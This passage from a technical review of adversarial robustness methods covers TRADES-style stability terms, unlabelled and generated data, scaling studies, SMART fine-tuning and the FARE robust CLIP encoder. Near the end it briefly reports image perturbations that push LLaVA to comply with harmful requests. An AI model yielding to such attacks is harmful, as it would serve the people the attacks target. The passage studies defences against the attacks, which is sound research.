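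The gain in clean accuracy may also be smaller than the table suggests. Elsewhere in the paper, Cui and colleagues report 63.40% clean accuracy for the final method, with the same 31.91% under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy also depends heavily on how flat the class averages are. They flatten these averages with a temperature, and increasing it from 1 to 4 raised clean accuracy from 59.99% to 65.76%, while robust accuracy changed by only half a point. The final loss sets both $a$ and $b$ to 5, which makes the weight of the squared error relative to the cross-entropy four times what it is in the KL divergence.

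In their most controlled comparison, they replaced only the KL divergence in an existing training recipe that uses millions of generated images. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 72.58% to 73.85% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 38.83% to 39.18%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 67.31% to 67.75%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.44% to 92.16%. The robustness gain on CIFAR-100 was 0.35 points with generated images and 1.62 without them. It may be smaller with generated images because the class averages mainly reduce overfitting, which is less of a problem with more data.

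### A required level instead of a weight

The weight $\beta$ has no natural scale, so someone who needs 85% clean accuracy can't tell in advance which value will provide it. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with ResNet-18, the right value was about 2, but they had to train a network for each value to find this out, and the right value could differ for another network or dataset.

In 2021, Alexander Robey and colleagues proposed stating the required level directly. With $L$ as the loss against the label, their problem is

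$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x' \text{ within } \epsilon \text{ of } x} L(\theta, x', y)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big] \le \rho$$

The network should be as robust as possible while its average loss on clean images stays below $\rho$. Training minimises the robust loss plus $\nu$ times the clean loss. As in the manifold method of Cerviño and colleagues, the multiplier $\nu$ rises while the clean loss is above $\rho$ and falls once it is below. One could also limit the robust loss and minimise the clean one.

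Robey and colleagues also showed that the worst-case problem is equivalent to a problem over probability distributions of perturbations. They therefore sampled perturbations with a version of PGD that adds random noise to each step.

The multiplier makes it easier to choose a point on the trade-off, but there is no obvious reason it should improve the trade-off itself. If $\nu$ settles at 2, the network is at a point where the gradient of the robust loss plus twice the clean loss is zero, and training with a fixed weight of 2 could reach the same point. Changing the weight during training might lead to a better solution, but that benefit would come from the schedule rather than the constraint.

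The level set for the robust loss applies to average cross-entropy, which doesn't translate directly into accuracy. Training can measure this loss only on the training data. Yang and colleagues' TRADES networks were far more robust on training images than on test images, so a network could easily meet the requirement in training and still miss it badly on new images. If no network of the chosen kind can reach the level, $\nu$ keeps growing.

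### Separate and mixed networks

If the two aims conflict, another option is to give them to different networks. Hongjun Wang and Yisen Wang's Generalist (2023) trains two copies of the same architecture, one only on clean images and the other only on attacked ones. A third set of weights follows a moving average of theirs:

$$\theta \leftarrow c\,\theta + (1 - c)\big[\gamma\,\theta_{\text{robust}} + (1-\gamma)\,\theta_{\text{clean}}\big]$$

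Averaging the weights of two independently trained networks usually produces a useless network, because similar units end up in different positions in each network. Generalist therefore copies the averaged weights back to both learners at intervals, which keeps the two close enough to average. Each learner can have its own learning rate and other settings, and only the averaged network is needed after training. The method still has a trade-off weight, which is now $\gamma$.

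Yatong Bai and colleagues instead keep both networks and mix their output probabilities:

$$p_{\text{mix}}(x) = (1 - \alpha)\, p_{\text{accurate}}(x) + \alpha \, p_{\text{robust}}(x)$$

This gives a simple guarantee. Suppose that under every allowed change, the robust network gives the right class a probability at least $m$ higher than any other class. In the worst case, an attacker makes the accurate network put all of its probability on one wrong class. The right class then still leads by at least $\alpha m - (1-\alpha)$ in the mixture, which is positive if

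$$m > \frac{1 - \alpha}{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.6$, the robust network needs a lead of more than 0.67. If its output under attack is (0.85, 0.15), the mixture gives the right class 0.51 and stays correct. If its output is (0.75, 0.25), the mixture gives the right class 0.45 and is wrong, even though the robust network alone is right.

On clean images, the accurate network can correct the robust one. If the accurate network gives the right class a probability of 0.99 and the robust network gives it only 0.4, the mixture gives it about 0.64. Mixing therefore works best if the robust network has high confidence when it is right, even under attack, and low confidence when it is wrong. Networks trained with TRADES often have low confidence in both cases, because the stability term discourages confident outputs on clean images. Bai and colleagues later addressed this by applying a nonlinear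 function to the robust network's scores. The function increases confidence where one class already has a clear lead, and it requires no retraining.

A mixture has to run two networks to classify each image. It also needs careful testing, because an attack has to fool both networks together. The guarantee helps only if $m$ is known, and for most networks $m$ is estimated from attacks that may have missed the worst change.

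Another approach needs less computation because it uses the accurate network only in training. In 2021, Jiequan Cui and colleagues trained an ordinary network alongside a robust one, and trained the robust network's scores on attacked images to match the ordinary network's scores on clean ones. Their WRN-34-20 has 88.70% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 53.57% under AutoAttack. Pang and colleagues' TRADES network with the same architecture has 86.43% and 54.39%, so training with the ordinary network seems to have raised clean accuracy by about two points and lowered robustness by just under one. *D2R* (2025) also trains a guide network and a target network, but combines squared error with the KL divergence, which responds more strongly to small changes in probability.

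An experiment by Wang, Ding and Wang suggests that it would be difficult to divide a network's weights into some for accuracy and others for stability, because the weights that matter most for robustness are also essential for accuracy. In an adversarially trained image classifier, they set to zero the 5% of weights that had received the largest gradients from attacked images. Accuracy under PGD fell from 43.60% to 3.70%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 85.04% to 29.82%. Removing a random 5% lowered the two figures by only three to four points.

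### Images near the boundary

Researchers also disagree about how to treat images that the network only just classifies correctly. Some methods give these images more weight in training, because they are the easiest to attack. GAIRAT, for example, weights each image by its estimated distance from the boundary. *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training* (Ge, 2023) lists it among the methods that treat examples unequally. Other methods, including HAT, try to reduce the pressure on images that are only just classified correctly.

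AutoAttack results count against giving more weight to examples near the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18, GAIRAT has 37.70% robust accuracy and MAIL, a similar method, has 39.60%. Adversarial training that averages the network's weights over time reaches 49.89%. However, MMA, which chooses a separate perturbation limit for each image, does no better than GAIRAT, with 37.20%. These figures come from several papers, but different experimental settings alone are unlikely to explain gaps of ten points or more.

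Wang, Ye and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and picked out the images it classified correctly but misclassified under an attack of only 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual limit. They then reduced the training perturbations for these images to 0.8/255 or to zero. Robust accuracy hardly changed, and clean accuracy improved with a suitable perturbation size. Reducing the perturbations for the other images made the network much less robust.

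They explain this as a misalignment between the input and the network's internal representation. Their proposed target, robust alignment, is that the representation $h$ in every layer should change in a straight line between the clean image and the attacked one:

$$h\big(x + \mu(x' - x)\big) - h(x) = \mu \big( h(x') - h(x) \big) \quad \text{for all } \mu \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

A network can therefore respond to a perturbation internally, as long as its answer stays the same. Jin and Rinard's activation penalty had a related aim and shares a limitation with this approach, which is that a locally linear function can still change sharply over a small distance.

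The experiment has a simpler explanation that doesn't require any assumption about internal representations. If a change of 0.8/255 to an image is enough to change the network's prediction, training is unlikely to make the prediction withstand a change ten times as large. Attacking that image at full strength during training may therefore distort the decision boundary without improving robustness.

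The definition can't serve directly as a loss, so Wang, Ye and colleagues use an interpolation penalty instead. They make two randomly altered versions of an image, $x_1$ and $x_2$, by the usual cropping and flipping, and attack each to get $x_1'$ and $x_2'$. The penalty compares

$$f\big(\mu x_1' + (1-\mu) x_2'\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \mu f(x_1) + (1 - \mu) f(x_2)$$

With $\mu = 1$, this compares the network's outputs for an attacked image and its clean version, as in TRADES. For other values, the penalty encourages the network's output for a blend of two attacked images to match the same blend of its outputs for the two clean images. The penalty doesn't use the label. Wang, Ye and colleagues prove that for very small perturbations it acts on the network's derivatives. They say it covers derivatives of all orders, but the sum in their theorem starts at the second order, so in this limit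 the penalty discourages curvature but not slope.

A second theorem shows that unlabelled data can close the gap between ordinary and robust accuracy in a simple problem with two Gaussian classes. It assumes that the unlabelled examples are new and independent, but the "unlabelled" images in the experiments are altered copies of the training images, so the theorem doesn't explain the results.

The full method, robust alignment adversarial training (RAAT), adds the penalty and the weaker perturbations for boundary images to ordinary adversarial training. This table compares it with adversarial training alone and with Cons-AT, an earlier method that asks for similar outputs on two attacked versions of an image. Each cell shows clean accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack:

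| Data and network | Adversarial training | Cons-AT | RAAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.92% / 46.74% | 83.42% / 47.72% | 83.69% / 47.94% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 87.49% / 50.96% | 86.90% / 50.83% | 87.54% / 51.76% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.56% / 25.02% | 58.53% / 25.39% | 58.53% / 25.65% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 59.95% / 27.27% | 60.84% / 27.74% | 59.89% / 27.81% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 46.32% / 17.07% | 46.54% / 17.60% | 46.77% / 17.88% |
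| Tiny ImageNet, WRN-28-10 | 47.79% / 20.00% | 50.12% / 20.64% | 49.32% / 21.30% |

RAAT is more robust than adversarial training in every row, by 0.5 to 1.3 points, and its clean accuracy is about as good or better. Compared with the TRADES networks from the same experiments, its robust accuracy is between 0.1 points lower and 1.3 points higher, and its clean accuracy is up to four points higher, though 1.8 points lower for the wide network on Tiny ImageNet. But Cons-AT already achieves much of the improvement, and RAAT's lead over it is often within the variation between runs.

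Wang, Ye and colleagues also added their method to ReBAT, one of the strongest recent methods that use no additional data. With a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 82.09% to 82.76% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.72% to 51.65%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 56.13% to 56.92% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 27.60% to 28.08%.

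## 2019 to 2026: unlabelled data, generated data and scale

A stability term compares a network's outputs for two versions of an image, so it can use unlabelled images. In 2019, two groups used this to add hundreds of thousands of web photographs to CIFAR-10. Later researchers replaced the photographs with images from generative models. Accuracy under AutoAttack has risen from 53.08% for the original TRADES network to 73.71%, and changes to the loss explain little of that rise.

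### Robust self-training

Robust self-training, which Raghunathan and colleagues later analysed for linear regression, comes from Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. On CIFAR-10 it works as follows:

1. Collect relevant images. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled part of 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from web searches. Carmon and colleagues trained a network to recognise the ten classes plus an eleventh, "none of these", and then removed everything close to a CIFAR-10 test image from the collection. From the rest, they kept the 50,000 images that this network most confidently placed in each of the ten classes.
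2. Guess the labels. An ordinary network with 96.0% test accuracy, trained only on CIFAR-10, labels the 500,000 new images. These guesses are known as pseudo-labels.
3. Train the robust network on both sets with the TRADES loss and $\beta = 6$. Half of every batch comes from CIFAR-10, so each new image counts a tenth as much as an original one.

The resulting WRN-28-10 had 89.7% clean accuracy and 62.5% accuracy under a PGD attack that they had tuned against it. Croce and Hein later measured 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack.

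Carmon and colleagues also tried using the new images only in the stability term, without pseudo-labels. Splitting the errors of their WRN-28-10 networks under the same PGD attack shows what each part contributes:

| Use of the 500,000 new images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Natural error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 54.1% | 15.5% | 30.4% |
| Stability term only | 83.2% | 56.5% | 16.8% | 26.7% |
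| Both terms, with pseudo-labels | 89.7% | 62.5% | 10.3% | 27.2% |

The stability term lowers boundary error by almost four points and slightly raises natural error. Adding pseudo-labels lowers natural error by more than six points and leaves boundary error about the same. So the stability term mainly improves stability, the pseudo-labels mainly improve accuracy, and most of the gain in robust accuracy comes from better clean accuracy. The two effects aren't fully separate, because an image that the network newly classifies correctly may still be vulnerable, which moves it from natural error to boundary error. The first network also used different training settings, because the settings for the other two led to overfitting without the extra images.

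Imperfect pseudo-labels can work nearly as well as true labels. SVHN, the house-number dataset, has 73,000 core training images and 531,000 easier extra ones. With a perturbation limit of 4/255, training on the core images alone gave 75.3% robust accuracy. Adding the extra images with pseudo-labels raised this to 86.0%, compared with 86.4% with their true labels.

### Why guessed labels are enough

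Carmon and colleagues explain this with two classes centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ in $d$ dimensions, with Gaussian noise around each centre. A simple learner multiplies each example by its label, $+1$ or $-1$, and uses the average as its weights. The average is $\mu$ plus noise that shrinks as the number of examples grows.

On clean inputs, the errors in the individual weights mostly cancel, but an attacker can make them add up, so robustness needs much more precise weights. If $n_0$ examples are enough for reasonable clean accuracy, robust accuracy needs $\epsilon^2 \sqrt{d/n_0}$ times as many, up to constant and logarithmic factors. This multiple can be large when $d$ is much larger than $n_0$.

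The additional examples don't need true labels. If a third of the pseudo-labels are wrong, they cancel half of the right ones, and the average tends towards $\mu/3$, which has the same direction as $\mu$. More examples still reduce the noise. Carmon and colleagues proved that self-training needs only $n_0$ labels, plus a number of unlabelled examples within a constant factor of what a fully labelled method would need. If only a share $\alpha$ of the unlabelled examples belongs to either class, the required number of relevant examples grows by a factor of $1/\alpha$.

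### Training without pseudo-labels

Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, tested the stability term more directly. Their unsupervised adversarial training has three versions:

- With online targets, the KL divergence pulls the output for the perturbed image towards the network's current output for the clean one. This is the stability term of virtual adversarial training with a ten-step PGD search.
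- With fixed targets, ordinary adversarial training uses pseudo-labels from a separate network.
- The combined version, UAT++, adds the two losses, with a weight of 5 on the stability term.

They kept the labels of 4,000 CIFAR-10 images and treated 32,000 others as unlabelled. Under a 20-step attack, training on the 4,000 alone gave 32.5% robust accuracy. Online targets raised this by 12.9 points, and UAT++ raised it by 21.6 points to 54.1%, close to the 55.5% they got with all the labels. The stability term alone therefore provided more than half of UAT++'s gain, a larger share than in Carmon and colleagues' experiment. On SVHN, online and fixed targets did about equally well.

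Uesato and colleagues argue that unlabelled images mainly improve stability. As evidence, they report that robust accuracy fell by less than ten points when they replaced up to half of the labels on the additional images with random wrong ones. This test is weaker than it looks, because the network can still learn a lot about what each class looks like from labels that are half wrong. If half of the frog images have the right label and the rest are spread over nine wrong classes, "frog" is still about nine times as common as any other label on those images.

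The label-free loss can also fail completely. Uesato and colleagues found that if the gradient passed through the clean output too, as in TRADES, the network learned to give every class the same probability on unlabelled images. This made the stability term zero and left test accuracy close to chance. On labelled images, the accuracy term prevents this. Carmon and colleagues also let the gradient through but saw no such collapse, so the collapse probably depends on the training setup. Penalising uncertain outputs as a precaution made their networks worse.

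For their main result, Uesato and colleagues added images from 80 Million Tiny Images to the full labelled training set. They tested these networks with a stronger attack that runs PGD towards each wrong class. Under this attack, the original TRADES network reached 52.58% accuracy. UAT++ reached 53.35% with 200,000 new images and a network of the same depth, and 56.30% with a network about three times as deep. Most of the improvement over TRADES therefore required the deeper network. AutoAttack lowered the best result only to 56.03%. Using 500,000 images reduced accuracy to 48.99%, which Uesato and colleagues attribute to the additional images being less relevant.

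### Stability under noise, with a proof

Carmon and colleagues also used random noise in place of the PGD search, as in the stability training of Zheng and colleagues. They combined it with randomised smoothing, which relies on the network being stable under random noise. Randomised smoothing classifies thousands of noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. If the most common answer leads by a large enough margin, no change to the image up to a certain Euclidean length can alter the result. The guarantee is statistical, with a 0.1% chance of error per image at their settings.

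This comparison is an unusually direct test of training for stability separately from accuracy. Two networks had the same architecture and training settings. One was trained on noisy images as ordinary labelled examples, while the other applied the label loss only to clean images and used the noisy copies in a stability term. The stability term lowered clean accuracy by about three points and raised verified accuracy at a Euclidean distance of 0.5 by 13 points. On a larger network, training on labelled noisy images gave better results for distances below 0.25, and the stability term gave better results for larger distances.

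Adding the 500,000 images raised verified accuracy from 58.6% to 63.8% at a distance of 0.435, which covers any change of up to 2/255 per pixel. Clean accuracy rose from 77.9% to 80.7%.

### Data, loss and network size

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, trained more than 150 networks to find out which choices matter. They compared the two losses on a WRN-28-10, using pseudo-labels for the additional images and an attack slightly stronger than AutoAttack:

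| Training loss | CIFAR-10 only: clean | CIFAR-10 only: robust | 500,000 more images: clean | 500,000 more images: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.85% | 50.80% | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| TRADES | 82.74% | 51.91% | 88.36% | 59.45% |

The new images add about 7.5 points of robust accuracy with either loss, while switching from adversarial training to TRADES adds about one. Researchers may have thought of using unlabelled data because they were separating stability from accuracy, but the separation isn't needed to benefit from the data. With pseudo-labels, the images are just as useful for adversarial training, which has no separate stability term.

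The one-point advantage of TRADES over adversarial training depends partly on the perturbation limit used in training. Without additional data, adversarial training with a limit of 9.6/255 instead of 8/255 reached 51.81% robust accuracy, almost the same as TRADES, and its clean accuracy was higher. With additional data, a similar increase in the limit closed only about a third of the gap.

The experiments also suggest that a label-free search works better when there are more images. On CIFAR-10 alone, replacing the KL divergence in the TRADES search with cross-entropy against the label raised robust accuracy from 51.91% to 52.76%. With the extra images, the same change lowered robust accuracy from 59.45% to 58.98%. These differences are small enough that some may be noise.

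Other improvements were about as large as the effect of the loss. Averaging the weights during training added 1.4 points without extra images and 0.7 with them, and replacing the ReLU with Swish, a smoother function, added about one. Gowal and colleagues then combined both changes with TRADES and a much larger network, a WRN-70-16. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 57.20% when trained on CIFAR-10 alone and 65.88% when trained with 500,000 additional images. A WRN-28-10 trained in much the same way with additional images reached 62.80%, so increasing the network from 36 million to 267 million parameters added about three points.

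### Generated images

80 Million Tiny Images is no longer available because its creators withdrew it over offensive content. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues replaced it with images from a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into new ones. They trained the diffusion model only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. An ordinary classifier supplied the pseudo-labels, and they trained the robust network on a mixture of real and generated images.

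A network with no robustness can still choose the labels, because it fails on perturbations that an attacker has searched for, and a generator is very unlikely to produce one by chance. Gowal and colleagues list this as one of the conditions under which the method should work. They write the method with the ordinary adversarial training loss, so in principle it doesn't need a separate stability term either.

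Adding generated images raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-70-16 from 57.14% to 66.10%, slightly more than adding the 500,000 real photographs did. In a side experiment, Gowal and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to the images of each class and drew a million samples, which were so blurry that they barely resembled photographs. Adding them still improved a WRN-28-10 by 0.93 points, as long as most images in each batch were real.

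Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, found that altering the training images more heavily could also help, though Carmon and colleagues had seen little or no benefit from it. The difference was weight averaging, which Rebuffi and colleagues combined with CutMix, a method that pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes their labels to match. When they also added diffusion images, a WRN-70-16 reached 64.20%. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) gives the loss as a version of TRADES in which the search for the perturbation uses the label but the stability term doesn't. The images have to be pasted together before the attack, because pasting them afterwards destroys the perturbation.

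Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, kept the TRADES loss and switched to a newer diffusion model that produces more realistic images. A WRN-70-16 trained with 50 million of these images reached 93.25% clean accuracy and 70.69% under AutoAttack, 4.58 points above the previous best. The network was no larger than before, so most of this gain probably came from the images and the longer training they allow. Cui and colleagues gained only 0.44 points by changing the stability term in a smaller version of this recipe.

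On CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues reached 42.67%, an improvement of 8.03 points. The larger benefit than on CIFAR-10 fits the view that a shortage of data limits robustness, because CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10.

### The limits of scale

Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 depends on network size, the number of training images and the quality of generated images. Earlier record-holding networks had used computation inefficiently. By balancing these factors better, Bartoldson and colleagues beat the previous record with 20% less computation for training and 70% less for classifying images. Their best network has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, and ranks first on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10.

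The fitted curves predict that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off at about 90%, so further progress through scaling alone would take a very large amount of compute. Bartoldson and colleagues also showed people the altered images that had fooled their best network. They estimate that human accuracy under such attacks would also level off near 90%, because some of the altered images no longer show the original class. A perfect score on this benchmark would therefore require giving some images the wrong label. This contradicts the usual assumption that a change of 8/255 is too small to alter the right answer.

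The table compares the main networks, with AutoAttack results throughout:

| Network | Additional images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Natural error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original TRADES, 2019 | none | 84.92% | 53.08% | 15.08% | 31.84% |
| Uesato and colleagues, 2019 | 200,000 photographs | 86.46% | 56.03% | 13.54% | 30.43% |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 500,000 photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% | 10.31% | 30.16% |
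| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | none | 85.29% | 57.20% | 14.71% | 28.09% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | 500,000 photographs | 91.10% | 65.88% | 8.90% | 25.22% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% | 6.75% | 22.56% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | generated | 93.68% | 73.71% | 6.32% | 19.97% |

In the cleanest comparison, between the two networks from 2020, additional photographs lowered natural error by 5.8 points and boundary error by 2.9, so about two thirds of the gain again came from clean accuracy. But from the second of these networks to the leader, boundary error fell by more than natural error, 5.3 points compared with 2.6. Boundary error is still about three times natural error, so instability remains the larger problem.

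### Denser samples or simply more data

Jin and Rinard remark that the benefits of unlabelled data are consistent with the manifold view. If robustness requires a function that varies little over the data manifold, sampling the manifold more densely should make such a function easier to learn. A simpler explanation is that more data help almost any method.

Some results support Jin and Rinard. The stability term reduced boundary error even without pseudo-labels. The images also have to come from roughly the right part of the input space. When Carmon and colleagues replaced their selected images with random ones from the same collection, the benefit almost disappeared. But most of the random images showed none of the ten classes, which made their pseudo-labels meaningless, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of density.

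Other results support the simpler explanation. Adversarial training gained as much from the new images as TRADES did. In Carmon and colleagues' theoretical example, unlabelled examples help by making the weights more precise, even though the data fill the whole space instead of lying on a manifold.

Adding samples closes the gaps between them only slowly when the manifold has many dimensions. In $k$ dimensions, multiplying the number of samples by 1,000 brings neighbours closer by a factor of $1000^{1/k}$. If the manifold has 30 dimensions, going from 50,000 images to 50 million reduces a typical gap from 10 to about 8. A change of 8/255 per pixel has a length of at most 1.74, so the regions in which training enforces stability would still be far apart. The network has to generalise from these regions to be stable in the gaps, much as it generalises from training images to classify new ones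 correctly.

Generated images are probably the strongest evidence for the manifold view. The diffusion model learned from the same 50,000 pictures as the classifier, so it adds an estimate of where realistic images lie but no new photographs. Better estimates have produced more robust networks. This is close to what manifold methods aim for, although the classifier receives the estimate as training examples rather than as a penalty. A better test would use generated images only in the stability term and check whether boundary error falls as the generator improves. In the closest existing experiment, Carmon and colleagues trained a network without pseudo-labels, but they used a single set of real photographs.

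## 2020 to 2026: stability terms in language and vision-language models

Language models and image encoders usually learn from huge collections of text or captioned images before they are trained for a particular task. A stability term can still compare a pretrained model's outputs at two related inputs, but the accuracy term may have few labels or none. The pretrained model then has to supply the labels, so its mistakes can affect the training.

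### Smoothing a language model's word embeddings

Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model on a smaller dataset for one task. Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, wanted to stop large language models from overfitting at this stage. With $\ell$ as the loss against the label, they add a stability term:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) + \lambda_s \max_{\|\tilde{x}_i - x_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \Big( \mathrm{KL}\big(f(\tilde{x}_i) \,\|\, f(x_i)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x_i) \,\|\, f(\tilde{x}_i)\big) \Big) \Big]$$

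The SMART paper cites virtual adversarial training and TRADES as earlier uses of this regulariser. Unlike TRADES, SMART applies the KL divergence in both directions. Its $x$ is the list of embeddings, the numbers that the model's first layer assigns to the words, because words themselves can't be changed by small amounts. A perturbed embedding needn't correspond to any real word.

The search takes a single step:

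1. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $10^{-5}$ to every number in the embeddings.
2. Compute the gradient of the two-way divergence, and divide it by its largest entry.
3. Move the embeddings by $10^{-3}$ times the result, then pull every number back to within $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ of its original value.

The step is a hundred times larger than the limit, so most coordinates whose gradient isn't tiny end up at the limit, much as in a PGD step that uses only the gradient's signs.

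SMART also penalises the difference between the model's current outputs and those produced by a moving average of its earlier weights, which discourages large changes during fine-tuning. The whole method takes about three times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

Jiang and colleagues tested it on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks. These are their results for BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, on two tasks that ask whether one sentence follows from another:

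| Fine-tuning | MNLI (393,000 training examples) | RTE (2,500 training examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 63.5% |
| Stability term only | 85.4% | 71.2% |
| Moving-average penalty only | 84.8% | 70.8% |
| Both | 85.6% | 71.2% |

The gain is much larger on RTE, the small dataset, as expected if overfitting were the problem. On MNLI, most of the gain comes from the stability term. On RTE, either penalty gives nearly the whole gain, and the 0.4-point difference between them is about one of the 276 evaluation examples. The large RTE improvement therefore seems to come from regularisation in general. With RoBERTa, a stronger model with 356 million parameters, SMART raised RTE accuracy from 86.6% to 92.0%.

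All these figures are clean accuracies. Jiang and colleagues tested robustness on ANLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool earlier models, and accuracy rose from 53.7% to 57.1%. But ANLI contains difficult ordinary sentences rather than small changes to sentences the model gets right, so the result doesn't show how stable the model is. As with virtual adversarial training, the demonstrated benefit is mainly to clean accuracy. The model still learns the right answers from labels, which can correct a wrong answer that the stability term would otherwise preserve.

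### A robust image encoder without labels

OpenAI released CLIP in 2021, after training it on 400 million pairs of images and captions. Its image encoder and text encoder each produce an embedding, and the embedding of a frog picture should be close to that of the text "A photo of a frog". CLIP can therefore classify images into any named classes without further training (zero-shot classification). Vision-language models such as LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use CLIP's image encoder to process images, so anyone who can attack the encoder can also attack these models.

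In 2023, Chengzhi Mao and colleagues made the encoder more robust with TeCoA, which is adversarial training on ImageNet's labels. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, point out two drawbacks. Training on one fixed list of classes can distort the embeddings of everything else. TeCoA's loss also depends only on an embedding's direction, so its length can drift, and LLaVA uses the length. Their own method, FARE, uses no labels and no text:

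$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x) = \max_{\|z - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\| \phi(z) - \phi_{\text{orig}}(x) \big\|_2^2$$

Here $\phi$ is the encoder in training and $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ is a frozen copy of the original. Schlarmann and colleagues don't cite TRADES, but the two losses are easy to compare:

| | TRADES | FARE |
|---|---|---|
| Source of accuracy | Labels, in a separate term | The original encoder's embedding of the clean image |
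| Outputs compared for stability | Current outputs for the clean and perturbed image | Current embedding of the perturbed image and original embedding of the clean one |
| Measure of difference | KL divergence | Squared Euclidean distance |
| Can the reference change during training? | Yes | No |
| Search for the perturbation | Ten PGD steps, without the label | Ten PGD steps, without the label |
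| Control over the trade-off | The weight $\beta$ | The perturbation limit used in training |

FARE's single term keeps the new embeddings close to the original ones and also makes them stable under perturbation. The allowed perturbations include leaving the image unchanged, so if the loss at an image is $L$, the new embeddings of the clean image and of every perturbed version are within $\sqrt{L}$ of the clean image's original embedding. They are therefore within $2\sqrt{L}$ of each other. The frozen reference also rules out the collapse that Uesato and colleagues saw, because an encoder that gave every image the same embedding would be stable but far from the original.

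Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned for two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation that CLIP's pretraining took. They then put the new encoder into LLaVA without retraining anything else. The scores are averages over two captioning and two question-answering datasets:

| Encoder in LLaVA | Clean | Attack, 2/255 | Attack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
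| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

FARE is better than TeCoA in every column when both are trained at the same limit, and its largest advantage is on clean images. Results with OpenFlamingo were similar, except that FARE trained at 2/255 was slightly worse than TeCoA under the stronger attack. In another test, the attacker tried to make LLaVA output a chosen sentence. The attack always succeeded with the original encoder but never with either encoder trained at 4/255, even after 10,000 steps.

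Training with labels still improves robustness on the labelled task. When both models are trained and attacked at 4/255, TeCoA, which uses ImageNet labels, has 44.3% robust accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 33.3% for FARE, which doesn't use labels. Averaged over 13 other datasets, robust accuracy under the same attack is nearly equal, at 31.9% for TeCoA and 32.4% for FARE, while FARE's clean accuracy is seven points higher.

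Two of those datasets show the limits of using the original model as the reference. On PCAM, a two-class set of tissue images, the original CLIP is hardly better than guessing, at 52.0%. The FARE encoder trained at 4/255 has 50.0% clean accuracy and 50.2% under attack, so it is stable but no more useful than a classifier that gives every image the same label. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs, the original was fairly good, but clean accuracy fell from 62.6% to 18.3%. A good reference evidently wasn't enough there, probably because training matches the new encoder to the original only on the images it uses, and ImageNet contains few images like these.

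The encoder also can't correct the language model behind it. Some attacks alter an image to make LLaVA comply with harmful requests. With the original encoder, LLaVA complied with 12 of 40 harmful requests when the image was unaltered and 24 when it was perturbed by up to 16/255. With the FARE encoder, it complied with 13 and 15, respectively. FARE removed most of the attack's effect, but it didn't reduce LLaVA's compliance when the image was unaltered.

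Several later methods again use text as a source of accuracy. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) uses text to guide the fine-tuning, *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) uses richer descriptions to generate the training perturbations, and *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) compares the embeddings of attacked images with those of captions. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) argues that fine-tuning on a classification dataset differs too much from CLIP's pretraining, which limits how well robustness transfers. The results of *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) fit this view. Encoders adversarially pretrained on web-scale images and captions had better zero-shot robustness than encoders adversarially trained on ImageNet alone, though the pretrained encoders were also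 larger.

### The same answer with and without pressure

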